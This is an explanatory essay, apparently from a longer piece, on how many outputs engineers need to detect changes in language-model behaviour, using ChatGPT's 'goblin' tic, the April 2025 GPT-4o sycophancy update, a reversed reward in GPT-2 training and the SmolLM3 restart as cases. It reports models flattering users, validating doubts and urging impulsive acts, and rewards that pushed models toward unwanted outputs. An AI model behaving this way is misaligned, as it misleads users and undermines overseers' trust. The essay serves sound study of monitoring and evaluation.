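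A rare kind of prompt can cause such an error. If one prompt in 1,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of 250 prompts has a 78% chance of containing none, while 2,050 later prompts have an 87% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast.

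Testing with artificial prompts avoids some of these difficulties but gives a narrower result. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from a precisely defined distribution and search in stages for increasingly extreme answers. They can estimate the probability of a rare behaviour, such as an extremely long answer, from as few as 200 outputs. But they warn that the estimate applies to their artificial prompts and doesn't show how often real users would see the behaviour.

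### Tasks with several steps

Some dangerous tasks require an agent to succeed at several steps in a row, and developers may test each step separately from a prepared starting point. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published test in which an agent failed all ten runs at each of four steps. It calculates how many single-step attempts the agent could make with 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing the whole task stays at or below 1%.

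If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record covers at least 169 attempts, or 185 by a computer-assisted proof, but it covers only 10 if the agent keeps the steps it has completed. The counts differ because an agent that loses all its progress needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps it needs only four in total. Both calculations make two assumptions that the forty failed runs don't test: that the agent has no other route to its goal, and that it is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than it was from the prepared starting point.

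## A rare word that became more common: ChatGPT's goblins

In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, a new version of ChatGPT's model, and users complained that it was strangely overfamiliar. The company started checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

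ChatGPT used the creatures in metaphors. *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a forum complaint by pants2 about a later version, quotes ChatGPT as saying "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". The sentence makes sense, and few readers would take it for a malfunction. The fault was that a harmless word appeared too often, and an engineer can find that only by comparing how often the word appears in two sets of outputs.

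OpenAI traced the cause in 2026, after the habit had become much more obvious in GPT-5.4. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added written instructions to their conversations. The instructions for the Nerdy personality included using playful language. OpenAI taught the model this style with a reward, a score that training pushes the model to increase, and unintentionally gave higher rewards for creature metaphors.

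Engineers compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, with 16 favouring the creature words. If the reward had no preference and the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would favour those words by chance about 1.3% of the time.

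### How much one goblin proves

People ask ChatGPT about fantasy games and folk tales, so some outputs contain "goblin" even when nothing is wrong. ChatGPT also used "goblin" and "gremlin" as metaphors well before GPT-5.1. The linguistics blog post *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (Ace Linguist, 2026) reports a search of old chats that found "gremlin" in November 2024 and "goblin" in March 2025.

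OpenAI's text gives only relative changes, so any calculation has to assume a base rate. Suppose one output in 1,000 contained "goblin" before the launch. A 175% rise would bring that to 2.75 in 1,000. An engineer who read 100 outputs would then have a 24% chance of seeing the word at least once, compared with 9.5% before the rise.

Finding exactly one goblin in 100 outputs makes the odds that the rate has risen about 2.3 times higher. This is weak evidence, and the figure assumes the engineer was already watching for goblins. A hundred outputs contain many unusual words that appear only once, and any of them could catch a reader's attention.

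### How many outputs the comparison takes

An engineer comparing two rates can raise a false alarm, concluding that the word has become more common when it hasn't, or miss a real rise. The usual approach is to fix the false-alarm rate and then choose a sample large enough to give the desired power, which is the chance of detecting a rise of a given size if it has happened. The calculations below use the common choices of a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. They are one-sided, meaning they test only for an increase.

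Start with the easier case, in which the engineer already knows the base rate, p₀, from a very large count of old outputs. If nothing has changed, n new outputs will contain n × p₀ goblins on average. The count varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(n × p₀(1 − p₀)). For a normal distribution, the chance of landing more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average is 5%, so the engineer raises the alarm when the count exceeds

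n × p₀ + 1.645 × √(n × p₀(1 − p₀))

If the rate has risen to p₁, the average count is n × p₁. For 80% power, this average has to lie 0.842 standard deviations above the alarm line, because a normal distribution has 80% of its values above that point. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

With p₀ at 0.1% and p₁ at 0.275%, n is about 3,000 for "goblin". For "gremlin", with p₁ at 0.152%, n is about 27,000. A smaller rise takes many more outputs because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. A 95% chance of detection, as used in earlier sections, would take about 6,200 outputs for "goblin".

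If the engineer doesn't know the old rate and has to sample outputs from both versions, both counts vary by chance and their variances add up. The number needed from each version is then approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

This gives about 7,600 outputs from each version for "goblin" and 58,000 from each for "gremlin". Not knowing the old rate raises the total for "goblin" from 3,000 to 15,200.

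The normal curve is a rough approximation when the counts are this small. In 3,000 outputs, the engineer expects three goblins if nothing has changed and about eight if the rate has risen. The formula sets the alarm threshold just below six, but under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, there is an 8.4% chance of six or more goblins by luck. Raising the alarm only at seven or more lowers that chance to 3.4% but reduces the power to 72%. To meet both targets, the engineer needs about 3,700 outputs and should raise the alarm at eight goblins. For "gremlin", the number of outputs needed barely changes, at about 28,000.

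When both versions are sampled, the equivalent check is Fisher's exact test, which measures how unlikely the observed split of goblins between the versions would be if the rates were equal. By a standard approximation, the test needs about 8,700 outputs from each version for "goblin" and 61,000 for "gremlin". The simpler formulas are good enough for planning, though they somewhat underestimate the number of outputs needed.

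The assumed base rate matters much more than the choice of test. The table uses the simpler formulas.

| Assumed base rate | "Goblin", old rate known | "Goblin", from each version | "Gremlin", old rate known | "Gremlin", from each version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 740 | 2,600 | 5,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7,600 | 27,000 | 58,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 76,000 | 270,000 | 580,000 |

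A given relative rise takes about ten times as many outputs to detect in a word that is ten times rarer, because the test depends on how many times the word appears rather than how many outputs are read. A much smaller relative change is detectable in a common word. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) searched for words that had become more common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT appeared. Their paper, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, gives two examples of noteworthy increases, from 0.1% to 1% of abstracts and from 50% to 60%. If the base rate is known, the tenfold rise takes about 300 texts to detect, and the rise of only a fifth takes about 160.

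### Is the comparison fair?

The formulas assume that only the model differs between the two samples. In practice, the users and their questions also change. If a popular fantasy game comes out in the same week as the new version, goblins will become more common in the outputs even if both versions respond to prompts in the same way. The engineer can avoid this problem by sending the same prompts to both versions.

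Longer answers can also cause a false alarm. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that a longer response gives every pattern more chances to appear. If answers become 30% longer and the model uses "goblin" at the same rate per word, the share of outputs containing it will rise by nearly 30%. The engineer should also compare uses per thousand words.

Goblins also cluster within conversations. pants2 reports three goblins in four messages. Once the word has appeared, it stays in the model's input for every later answer, and the model may repeat it. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post about the habit, told GPT-5.5 that they liked its goblins, and goblins then appeared in every other turn.

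If the engineer samples whole conversations of ten outputs, and the correlation between outputs in the same conversation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The engineer then has to read about 11,000 outputs instead of 3,000. Taking one output from each conversation avoids the increase.

Finally, the old version may already have the fault. OpenAI says the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1, and the chats at Ace Linguist suggest the same. Comparing each version only with the one before it shows the latest increase, not the total. Three successive rises of 40% would nearly triple the rate. Detecting each rise would take more than 22,000 outputs, while detecting the same total rise in one step would take about 3,000. It helps to keep counts from a much older version, or from text written by people.

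### When nobody knows which word to watch

The sample size of 3,000 applies to an engineer who already suspects "goblin". Without the researcher's request, the team might have had to test every common word. If it tested 10,000 unchanged words with a 5% false-alarm rate per word, it could expect up to 500 false alarms and would have to distinguish a real rise in "goblin" from them.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. It works because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. If each of 10,000 tests has a false-alarm rate of 0.05/10,000, or 0.0005%, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. This raises the alarm threshold from 1.645 standard deviations above the average to 4.417.

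The table shows how this affects the sample size, assuming a known base rate of 1 in 1,000 and 80% power to detect the word that has changed.

| Words tested | False-alarm rate per word | Outputs for "goblin" | Outputs for "gremlin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3,000 | 27,000 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 5,800 | 55,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | 11,000 | 110,000 |

Testing 10,000 words instead of one takes only about four times as many outputs, because extreme counts quickly become unlikely as the threshold for an alarm rises. The engineer can use the same sample for every word. However, the normal approximation is least accurate for such extreme counts, and a Poisson calculation for "goblin" gives about 14,500 outputs instead of 11,000. If the engineer has to sample both versions, the normal approximation gives about 34,000 from each.

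A hint from a reader shortens the list of words to test, so fewer outputs are needed. If the researcher's two words had been on a list of 20 suspected tics, about 5,800 outputs would have been enough. But the outputs that suggested a word shouldn't also be used to test it. Someone who notices "goblin" three times in a week of chats and then tests those same chats will naturally find that the word is common in them. Wu and colleagues recommend finding candidate words in one sample and testing them on another. OpenAI largely did this, since the researcher had noticed the words in a few answers and the team measured them across ChatGPT.

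A team with no hint about which word to check can narrow the choices with a smaller search first. A program tests 10,000 words on 3,000 outputs at the loose 5% threshold, a person picks the 20 oddest words that pass, and the program tests those 20 on 5,800 new outputs. This uses 8,800 outputs instead of the 11,000 needed for a single search. But "goblin" has to pass both tests, each with 80% power, so the chance of catching it falls to 64%, before counting the risk that the person leaves it off the list. If outputs are easy to obtain, the single search is better.

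### Real changes that are not faults

The correction removes words that rose by luck, but many others will really have changed in frequency. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compared research papers on language technology from before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that 9,353 of 71,993 words (13%) had changed significantly in frequency. Some of these changes reflected new topics, such as a fall in "embedding" and a rise in "prompt". Others reflected style, such as "utilize" gaining on "use". To see which changes came from language models, Miletić and Falk also had a model improve 3,000 passages from older papers and compared the results with the originals, which kept the topic the same.

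A team can also ignore changes that are too small to matter. Kobak and colleagues tracked about 26,600 words across 14.4 million abstracts without choosing the words in advance. They projected each word's frequency for 2024 from its trend in 2021 and 2022, then measured the excess over that projection as a ratio and as a difference in percentage points. The ratio picks out rare words such as "delves", which was 28 times as common as expected. The difference picks out common words such as "potential", whose share of abstracts was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected.

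They chose their thresholds so that most words in the years before the Covid pandemic fell well below them. The thresholds therefore account for how much word use ordinarily changes from year to year, instead of chance alone. An engineer could set thresholds the same way using several past releases of a model. Real events can still push a word above the threshold. In 2015, for example, "ebola" was about ten times as common as expected.

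Somebody then has to sort the list. Kobak's group labelled 829 excess words by hand as content or style. Nearly all the excess words from the pandemic were content words, while 319 of the 382 from the first half of 2024 were style words. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) tracked the 10,000 most frequent words in computer science abstracts and used an LLM judge for the sorting. The remaining list can still be long. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) started with the 20,000 most common English words, merged the forms of each word, leaving 14,484, and found slightly more than a thousand that language models had affected.

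### Reading and counting

Reading the 3,000 outputs for "goblin" takes 50 hours at one output a minute. If the engineer has to sample both versions, the reading takes about 250 hours for "goblin" and about 1,900 hours, or 48 working weeks, for "gremlin". A program can count both words in all those outputs almost immediately.

People are also poor at this kind of counting, because a reader who is following the meaning of an answer may not notice a passing metaphor. The team therefore has to count both versions with the same method. Suppose a reader notices only half the goblins after the launch, and the team compares that count with a machine-counted base rate of 1 per 1,000 outputs. The reader will report 1.375 per 1,000, so a rise of 175% will look like one of about 38%.

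A program that counts words can also detect much smaller changes. With a million outputs from each version, it could detect a rise of about 11% in a word that appears in one output in 1,000, or of about 25% if it were testing 10,000 words at once. Arena, a website where people compare models, plotted how often successive GPT models had used "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" in its own traffic. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena as confirming the increase with the words "It's true."

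But a program that counts words can't tell whether a word belongs where it appears. OpenAI's later search found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Wu and colleagues suggest reporting both the share of responses that contain a pattern and the share in which its use is unnecessary or inappropriate. Measuring the second requires a person, or at least a judge that understands the context.

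This need not take much reading, because the program can pull out the outputs that contain the word. Suppose a reader examines the hits from the old version and finds that 60% were appropriate, for instance because the user had asked about goblins. If the rate of appropriate uses stays constant, unprompted uses rise from 0.4 to 2.15 per 1,000 outputs, more than a fivefold increase. A test that counts only unprompted uses then needs about 1,700 outputs instead of 3,000. A program could approximate that count by skipping conversations in which the user mentions goblins first.

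A word count also misses a tic that no fixed set of words captures, such as comparing everything to small mischievous animals, with a different animal each time. A reader might well notice this habit before any single word became common enough for a program to flag. A shift towards warmth or flattery in every answer is hard to detect by counting words for the same reason.

### Looking where the goblins were

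During the GPT-5.4 investigation, OpenAI found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". Dividing the second figure by the first gives an enrichment of about 27. If one response in 1,000 contained a goblin overall, the rate was about 2.7% for Nerdy and 0.034% for everything else. A Nerdy response was therefore about 78 times as likely as any other response to mention goblins. (This treats every mention as a separate response, although some responses contained several.)

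To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one goblin, a reader would need 2,995 responses drawn from all traffic but only 111 from Nerdy. Reading only Nerdy responses would shorten a comparison of rates by about as much. If goblins were already 27 times as common in Nerdy as in all traffic before GPT-5.1, and rose by 175% there as they did elsewhere, about 110 Nerdy responses would have been as informative for the comparison as 3,000 random ones. Reading them would have taken less than two hours instead of 50.

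The actual rise under Nerdy was eventually much steeper. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 compared with GPT-5.2. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, to about 40 times the earlier rate. They rose by 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality, and fell under Efficient and Professional. If the earlier rate under Nerdy was 3 in 1,000, the later one was about 12%. Reading 13 Nerdy responses and raising the alarm if any of them mentioned a goblin would then give 80% power, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

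In November 2025, nobody knew to look at Nerdy specifically, but the engineers knew which personalities existed and could have sampled each one separately. Testing six personalities lowers the false-alarm rate allowed for each test to 0.05/6, which increases the sample needed from Nerdy from about 110 responses to 170. Taking 170 from each of the six makes about 1,000 responses, a third of the size of the random sample. To estimate the rate across ChatGPT, the team would then have to weight each personality's rate by its share of traffic.

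The same approach works for any other way engineers can divide traffic using the logs, such as by language or device type, though each extra division means more tests.

A small sample from the wrong group can mislead. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* asked five GPT versions, ten times each, what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins once each, and the three newer versions never did. Ten outputs without a goblin are compatible with a rate as high as 26%. The test also sent its questions directly to the models, without the Nerdy personality, and most of the other questions asked for a single word, which leaves no room for a metaphor. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* took the results as evidence against an explanation based on human feedback in training. After OpenAI published its account of the Nerdy reward, the author added a link to it and conceded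 the point.

Sampling only Nerdy outputs couldn't have shown that the habit had spread beyond them. OpenAI tracked mentions of the creatures over training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The reward applied only to the Nerdy outputs, but training on them changed the same weights that produce all other answers. Outputs that mentioned creatures also ended up among the examples for later training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without its Nerdy personality.

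That spread is harder to measure from ordinary traffic. At a base rate of 0.034%, detecting a 64% rise like the one under the default personality takes about 53,000 outputs. If the engineer expects the word to become more common in both groups together, it is much easier to track it under the Nerdy personality and treat a rise there as a warning for the rest.

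## A small change of tone in every answer: the GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more flattering, and withdrew the update within days. Flattery can affect every answer, but it takes many forms, so it is harder to detect by counting words than frequent mentions of goblins.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

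The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the model's written instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

### What the testers noticed and what OpenAI decided

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests in its launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings, choices and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

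The third check was less favourable. Experienced staff spend a lot of time talking to each new model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about the change in tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three of them said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the formal test results did not include that discussion.

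OpenAI still had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It launched it because users had responded well, and has since said that this was the wrong call.

The A/B test was poor evidence that the testers were wrong. If people enjoy flattery, a more flattering model should do well in a test of what people enjoy, so the good result was at least as likely if the testers were right as if they were wrong. Including more users in the test would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the model.

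### Why no single answer settles it

A rare failure such as a stray Korean sentence is strong evidence once somebody sees it, but it is hard to find. A change of tone affects every output, though each output is only weak evidence of the change.

Suppose a reader scores outputs for flattery, and the scores follow a normal distribution whose average rose by 0.1 standard deviations with the update. The new version is e^(0.1x − 0.005) times as likely as the old one to produce an output that scores x standard deviations above the old average. This ratio is 1.10 for an output one standard deviation above the old average, and only 1.34 for an extremely flattering output three standard deviations above it.

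If the change is real, a typical output multiplies the odds in its favor by e^0.005, so 600 outputs typically multiply them by about 20. But the reader has to score all 600 and combine the scores, because no single output provides enough evidence on its own.

### The sample size for an average

As with the goblins, the engineer sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, tests only for an increase, and wants 80% power. The scores have standard deviation σ, and their average rises by δ. The average of n scores has variance σ²/n, so the difference between the averages of two separate samples of that size has variance 2σ²/n.

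The engineer raises the alarm if the difference exceeds 1.645 × √(2σ²/n). For 80% power, δ has to lie another 0.842 × √(2σ²/n) above that line. Therefore

δ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(2σ²/n)

and solving for n gives

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × (σ/δ)²

The squared sum is about 6.18. If δ is 0.1σ, then σ/δ is 10 and n is 2 × 6.18 × 100, or about 1,240 outputs from each version. Reading all 2,480 takes 41 hours at one output a minute. If the engineer already knows the old average from a very large sample, about 620 outputs from the new version are enough.

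The calculation assumes that the scores are independent, which in practice means one output per prompt, and that they have the same spread in both versions. Both sets of prompts must come from the same mix of uses. The scorer must apply the same standard throughout, without knowing which version produced each output.

What the scores measure also matters. Kaplan fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice for *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven traits did not change, although some individual traits clearly did. A general quality score could hide a rise in flattery in the same way.

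OpenAI tests many adjustments independently and then combines them in a single update. It says each of the changes in this update had looked beneficial. If four changes each raise flattery by 0.1 standard deviations and the effects add up, detecting the effect of any one change takes 1,240 outputs per version, while detecting their combined effect takes 77.

### Giving both versions the same prompts

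Much of the variation in flattery comes from the prompts. For example, any version is more likely to praise a user who shares a poem than one who asks for a tax rate. If both versions answer the same prompts, the engineer can remove that variation by subtracting one version's score from the other's on each prompt.

The variance of the difference is σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², or 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two versions' scores on the same prompt. The number of pairs is then

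n = 2(1 − ρ) × (1.645 + 0.842)² × (σ/δ)²

With ρ at 0.8 and δ at 0.1σ, n is about 250 pairs, or 500 outputs to read instead of 2,480. Miller (2024) gives a general version of this formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and calls the gain from pairing "free".

A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic for single outputs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference is usually about the same as one model's variance. This means 2(1 − ρ) is about 1, so the correlation ρ is about 0.5. Most of those scores marked answers right or wrong, and the correlation could be different for tone scores.

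| Rise in the average score | Outputs from each version, separate prompts | Pairs, if ρ = 0.5 | Pairs, if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,240 | 620 | 250 |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 310 | 155 | 62 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 50 | 25 | 10 |

The smallest figures are slightly too low, because the engineer also has to estimate the standard deviation from the sample.

Averaging several outputs per prompt raises the correlation, but may not save any reading. Suppose ρ is 0.5 for single outputs, and the rest of the variation is randomness in each answer. With four outputs per prompt from each version, the correlation between the averages rises to 0.8, and 155 prompts are enough to detect the original shift. That still requires reading about 1,240 outputs, the same number as in 620 pairs of single outputs. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to make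 its answers less random, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), an LLM judge rated outputs for quality on a seven-point scale without knowing which version had produced them. Each prompt had one output from an altered model and two from the original. The difference between the altered model's rating and the original's average had a standard deviation of 0.84 points. Detecting a change of 0.1 points would therefore take about 440 prompts (6.18 × 0.84²/0.1²) and about 1,310 outputs.

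### Blind choices between two answers

Readers may find it easier to say which of two answers is more flattering than to give each a score. If the versions are equally flattering, the new one should be chosen 50% of the time. The number of comparisons needed to detect a higher share, p, is

n = [1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

For p = 55%, this is (0.8225 + 0.4189)²/0.0025, or about 620 comparisons. For p = 52%, it is about 3,900. Each comparison means reading two outputs, so at one output a minute the reading takes about 21 hours in the first case and 130 in the second.

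These figures assume that each comparison uses a new prompt, that the reader doesn't know which version is which, and that the order of the answers is random. They also assume no ties. If readers see no difference in 30% of pairs, 620 decisive choices take about 880 pairs.

Readers who choose the more flattering of two answers don't record how much more flattering it is. If scores are normally distributed and the two scores in each pair have a correlation of 0.5, a rise of 0.1 standard deviations in the average score makes the new answer the more flattering one in 54% of pairs. Detecting that rise takes about 960 pairs if readers choose between the answers, compared with 620 if they score both. Choosing can still be the better method if readers' scores are erratic.

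The result can depend on how the question is worded. Asking which answer people prefer would probably have repeated the A/B test's mistake, because a preference for the new version would have looked like an improvement. The choice of prompts can also change the result. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) used LLM judges to compare programming answers on behalf of different kinds of user. For a beginner, one model's win rate over another rose from 9% with standard test prompts to 94% with prompts rewritten to suit that user.

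It is essential that readers not know which version wrote each answer. *Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge its own answers against those of another model. The other model's win rate fell by 13 points when GPT-4o was told which answers were its own. People may be more or less biased than that, but even half that bias would outweigh a real difference of five points.

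### What an expert's impression is worth

OpenAI's testers probably read far fewer than 1,240 outputs each, but they could still have been right. OpenAI has not published the size of the shift, but users complained almost immediately, which suggests it was much larger than 0.1 standard deviations. At half a standard deviation, 50 outputs from each version are enough to detect the shift, and a tester could read that many in a few long conversations.

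A practised reader can also combine many signs of flattery, such as compliments, exclamation marks and agreement with bad plans. Suppose ten such signs vary independently and each rises by 0.1 of its standard deviation. Measured in those units, their sum rises by 1 and has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16, so the combined rise is 0.32 standard deviations. The sample needed falls from 1,240 outputs per version to about 124. If every pair of signs has a correlation of 0.3, the sample needed falls only to about 460.

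Long conversations give readers more evidence. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people trying to tell human group discussions from AI-generated ones had the most difficulty with very short conversations. Some habits, such as being too eager to keep a conversation going, may not show in a single answer.

There seems to be no published blind test of whether expert testers can tell an updated chatbot from the previous version. *What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the closest measurement. It recruited 50 people online to compare two groups of ten short texts, which a language model had written from slightly different prompts. In one task, the systematic difference was a doctor's gender, and fewer than 60% of people found it. In the other, it was the crops on a farm, which only 25% found, while 54% reported differences that were not systematic.

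Most of these readers were not AI experts, and they read texts of about 30 words. But experts can be unreliable too. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts judged whether therapy transcripts involved a human therapist or an AI. They were right 56% of the time. Always answering "AI" would have been right 67% of the time, because two-thirds of the transcripts involved an AI. The experts' agreement with each other was barely better than chance. However, they judged the transcripts one at a time, while a tester who knows the old version of a model well can compare the new one with it.

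A complaint is stronger evidence of a change when testers rarely complain about an unchanged model. Suppose 60% of testers would call a more flattering model "off", and 30% would say the same of an unchanged one. If three out of five testers complain, their responses multiply the odds of a real change by (0.6/0.3)³ × (0.4/0.7)², or about 2.6. If only 5% would complain about an unchanged model, the same result multiplies the odds by about 300. Both figures are valid only if the testers formed their opinions independently. If two of the three complained only after reading the first complaint in a shared channel, the three complaints are little more evidence than one.

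A team can measure this false-alarm rate by occasionally giving testers the old model under a new name. Kaplan checks LLM judges similarly, by comparing two sets of outputs from the same model, which should differ only by chance.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. That policy will delay good updates if testers raise many false alarms, so a blind comparison would be a useful middle step. Once a tester suggests that the model has become too flattering, colleagues can check only that on new prompts. Five people could split 250 pairs of answers and finish in less than two hours each.

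### When the reader's standards change

Testers and users often compare a new model with their memory of an old one, and their standards may have changed since. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million blind votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models, and used only models that had not changed. On average, 17.1% of votes called both answers bad. For the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from May 2023 to August 2024. It also rose among votes by the same person.

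An engineer who ignored this could easily raise a false alarm. Suppose a team collects 10,000 such verdicts one month and 10,000 the next, and the share of bad ones rises from 17.1% to 18.8% because people have become harder to please. Using a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the team would conclude about 93% of the time that the unchanged model had got worse, and a bigger sample would make this mistake more likely.

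Choices between two answers drifted much less. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Chen and colleagues also found they could remove most of the drift in the other verdicts by measuring how ratings of other unchanged models had shifted over the same period.

Public complaints are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracked Reddit posts about Anthropic's Claude 4.1, which performed worse in late August 2025 because of an acknowledged bug. Some users kept reporting a decline after Anthropic marked the bug as fixed. They may have lost confidence in the model, or a fault may have remained, and the posts alone aren't enough to tell which.

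A blind comparison on the same day avoids the problem if the older version is a sound reference. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was among those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. To see the whole increase in flattery, the team would also have needed outputs from an older model.

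## How often to look during training: a reversed reward in 2019 and the SmolLM3 restart

A model in training changes with every step, or update of its weights, so how long a bug goes unnoticed depends on how often people read outputs as well as how many they read. A single output would have revealed the reversed reward in 2019, but reading outputs would probably not have revealed the bug behind the SmolLM3 restart.

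### A reversed reward that ran overnight

In 2019, OpenAI researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a chosen style. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the method and one accident. Paid labellers picked the best of four continuations of the same passage. A second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the reward. A penalty kept GPT-2 from drifting too far from ordinary text.

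While reorganising their code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually produce incoherent text, but with both reversed, the model was optimised for the worst ratings while still writing natural English. Labellers had been instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so GPT-2 quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the passage it was continuing.

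Close to 100% of outputs were affected, so anyone who read one would have noticed the failure. But the researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished, so the inspection interval, T, was in effect the whole run.

Reading ten of the model's continuations every 50,000 episodes would have taken the team about half an hour over the entire run. Its runs normally lasted 2 million episodes, each with one passage and one continuation. A continuation was 24 tokens, or about 18 words, which takes about five seconds to read.

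People may have been reading the outputs during the faulty run. In some of the team's experiments, labellers rated new outputs throughout training, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) says that ratings typically arrived about 30 minutes after the outputs were generated. If the faulty run was one of these experiments, labellers spent the night giving the text very low ratings, and the reversed reward trained the model to produce more of it. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeller stop the training, as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop a production line. Inspecting outputs gets a faulty run stopped sooner only if the reader can stop it or wake someone who can.

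Similarly, when the quality of the labellers' ratings fell, the team often found out only after a run was over, and sometimes well after.

### A model that was weaker than it should have been

SmolLM3 is a small open model from the AI company Hugging Face. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), also from Hugging Face, describes how the team restarted the model's training after 1 trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens.

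The model was slightly too big to train on one chip, so the software split each layer's weights between two. The weights start as random numbers, and each chip should have drawn its own. Because of a bug, both chips used the same random seed, the number that determines the draw, so the starting weights in the two halves were correlated. The model still learned, but less efficiently.

Other faults had appeared quickly. Training speed collapsed within hours of the first launch, and the team traced the problem to storage and then to the data-loading software. After those repairs, the run went smoothly for two days. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, was falling as expected, and benchmark scores were rising.

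The scores were rising too slowly, though. The team had kept checkpoints from SmolLM2, an earlier model with 1.7 billion parameters, and could compare the two models after the same amount of training. SmolLM3 was doing worse, even though it had more parameters (3 billion) and better data. The engineers had already tested nearly every other change from SmolLM2, so they suspected the splitting. They trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model with splitting and one without, saw that the split version did worse, and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap.

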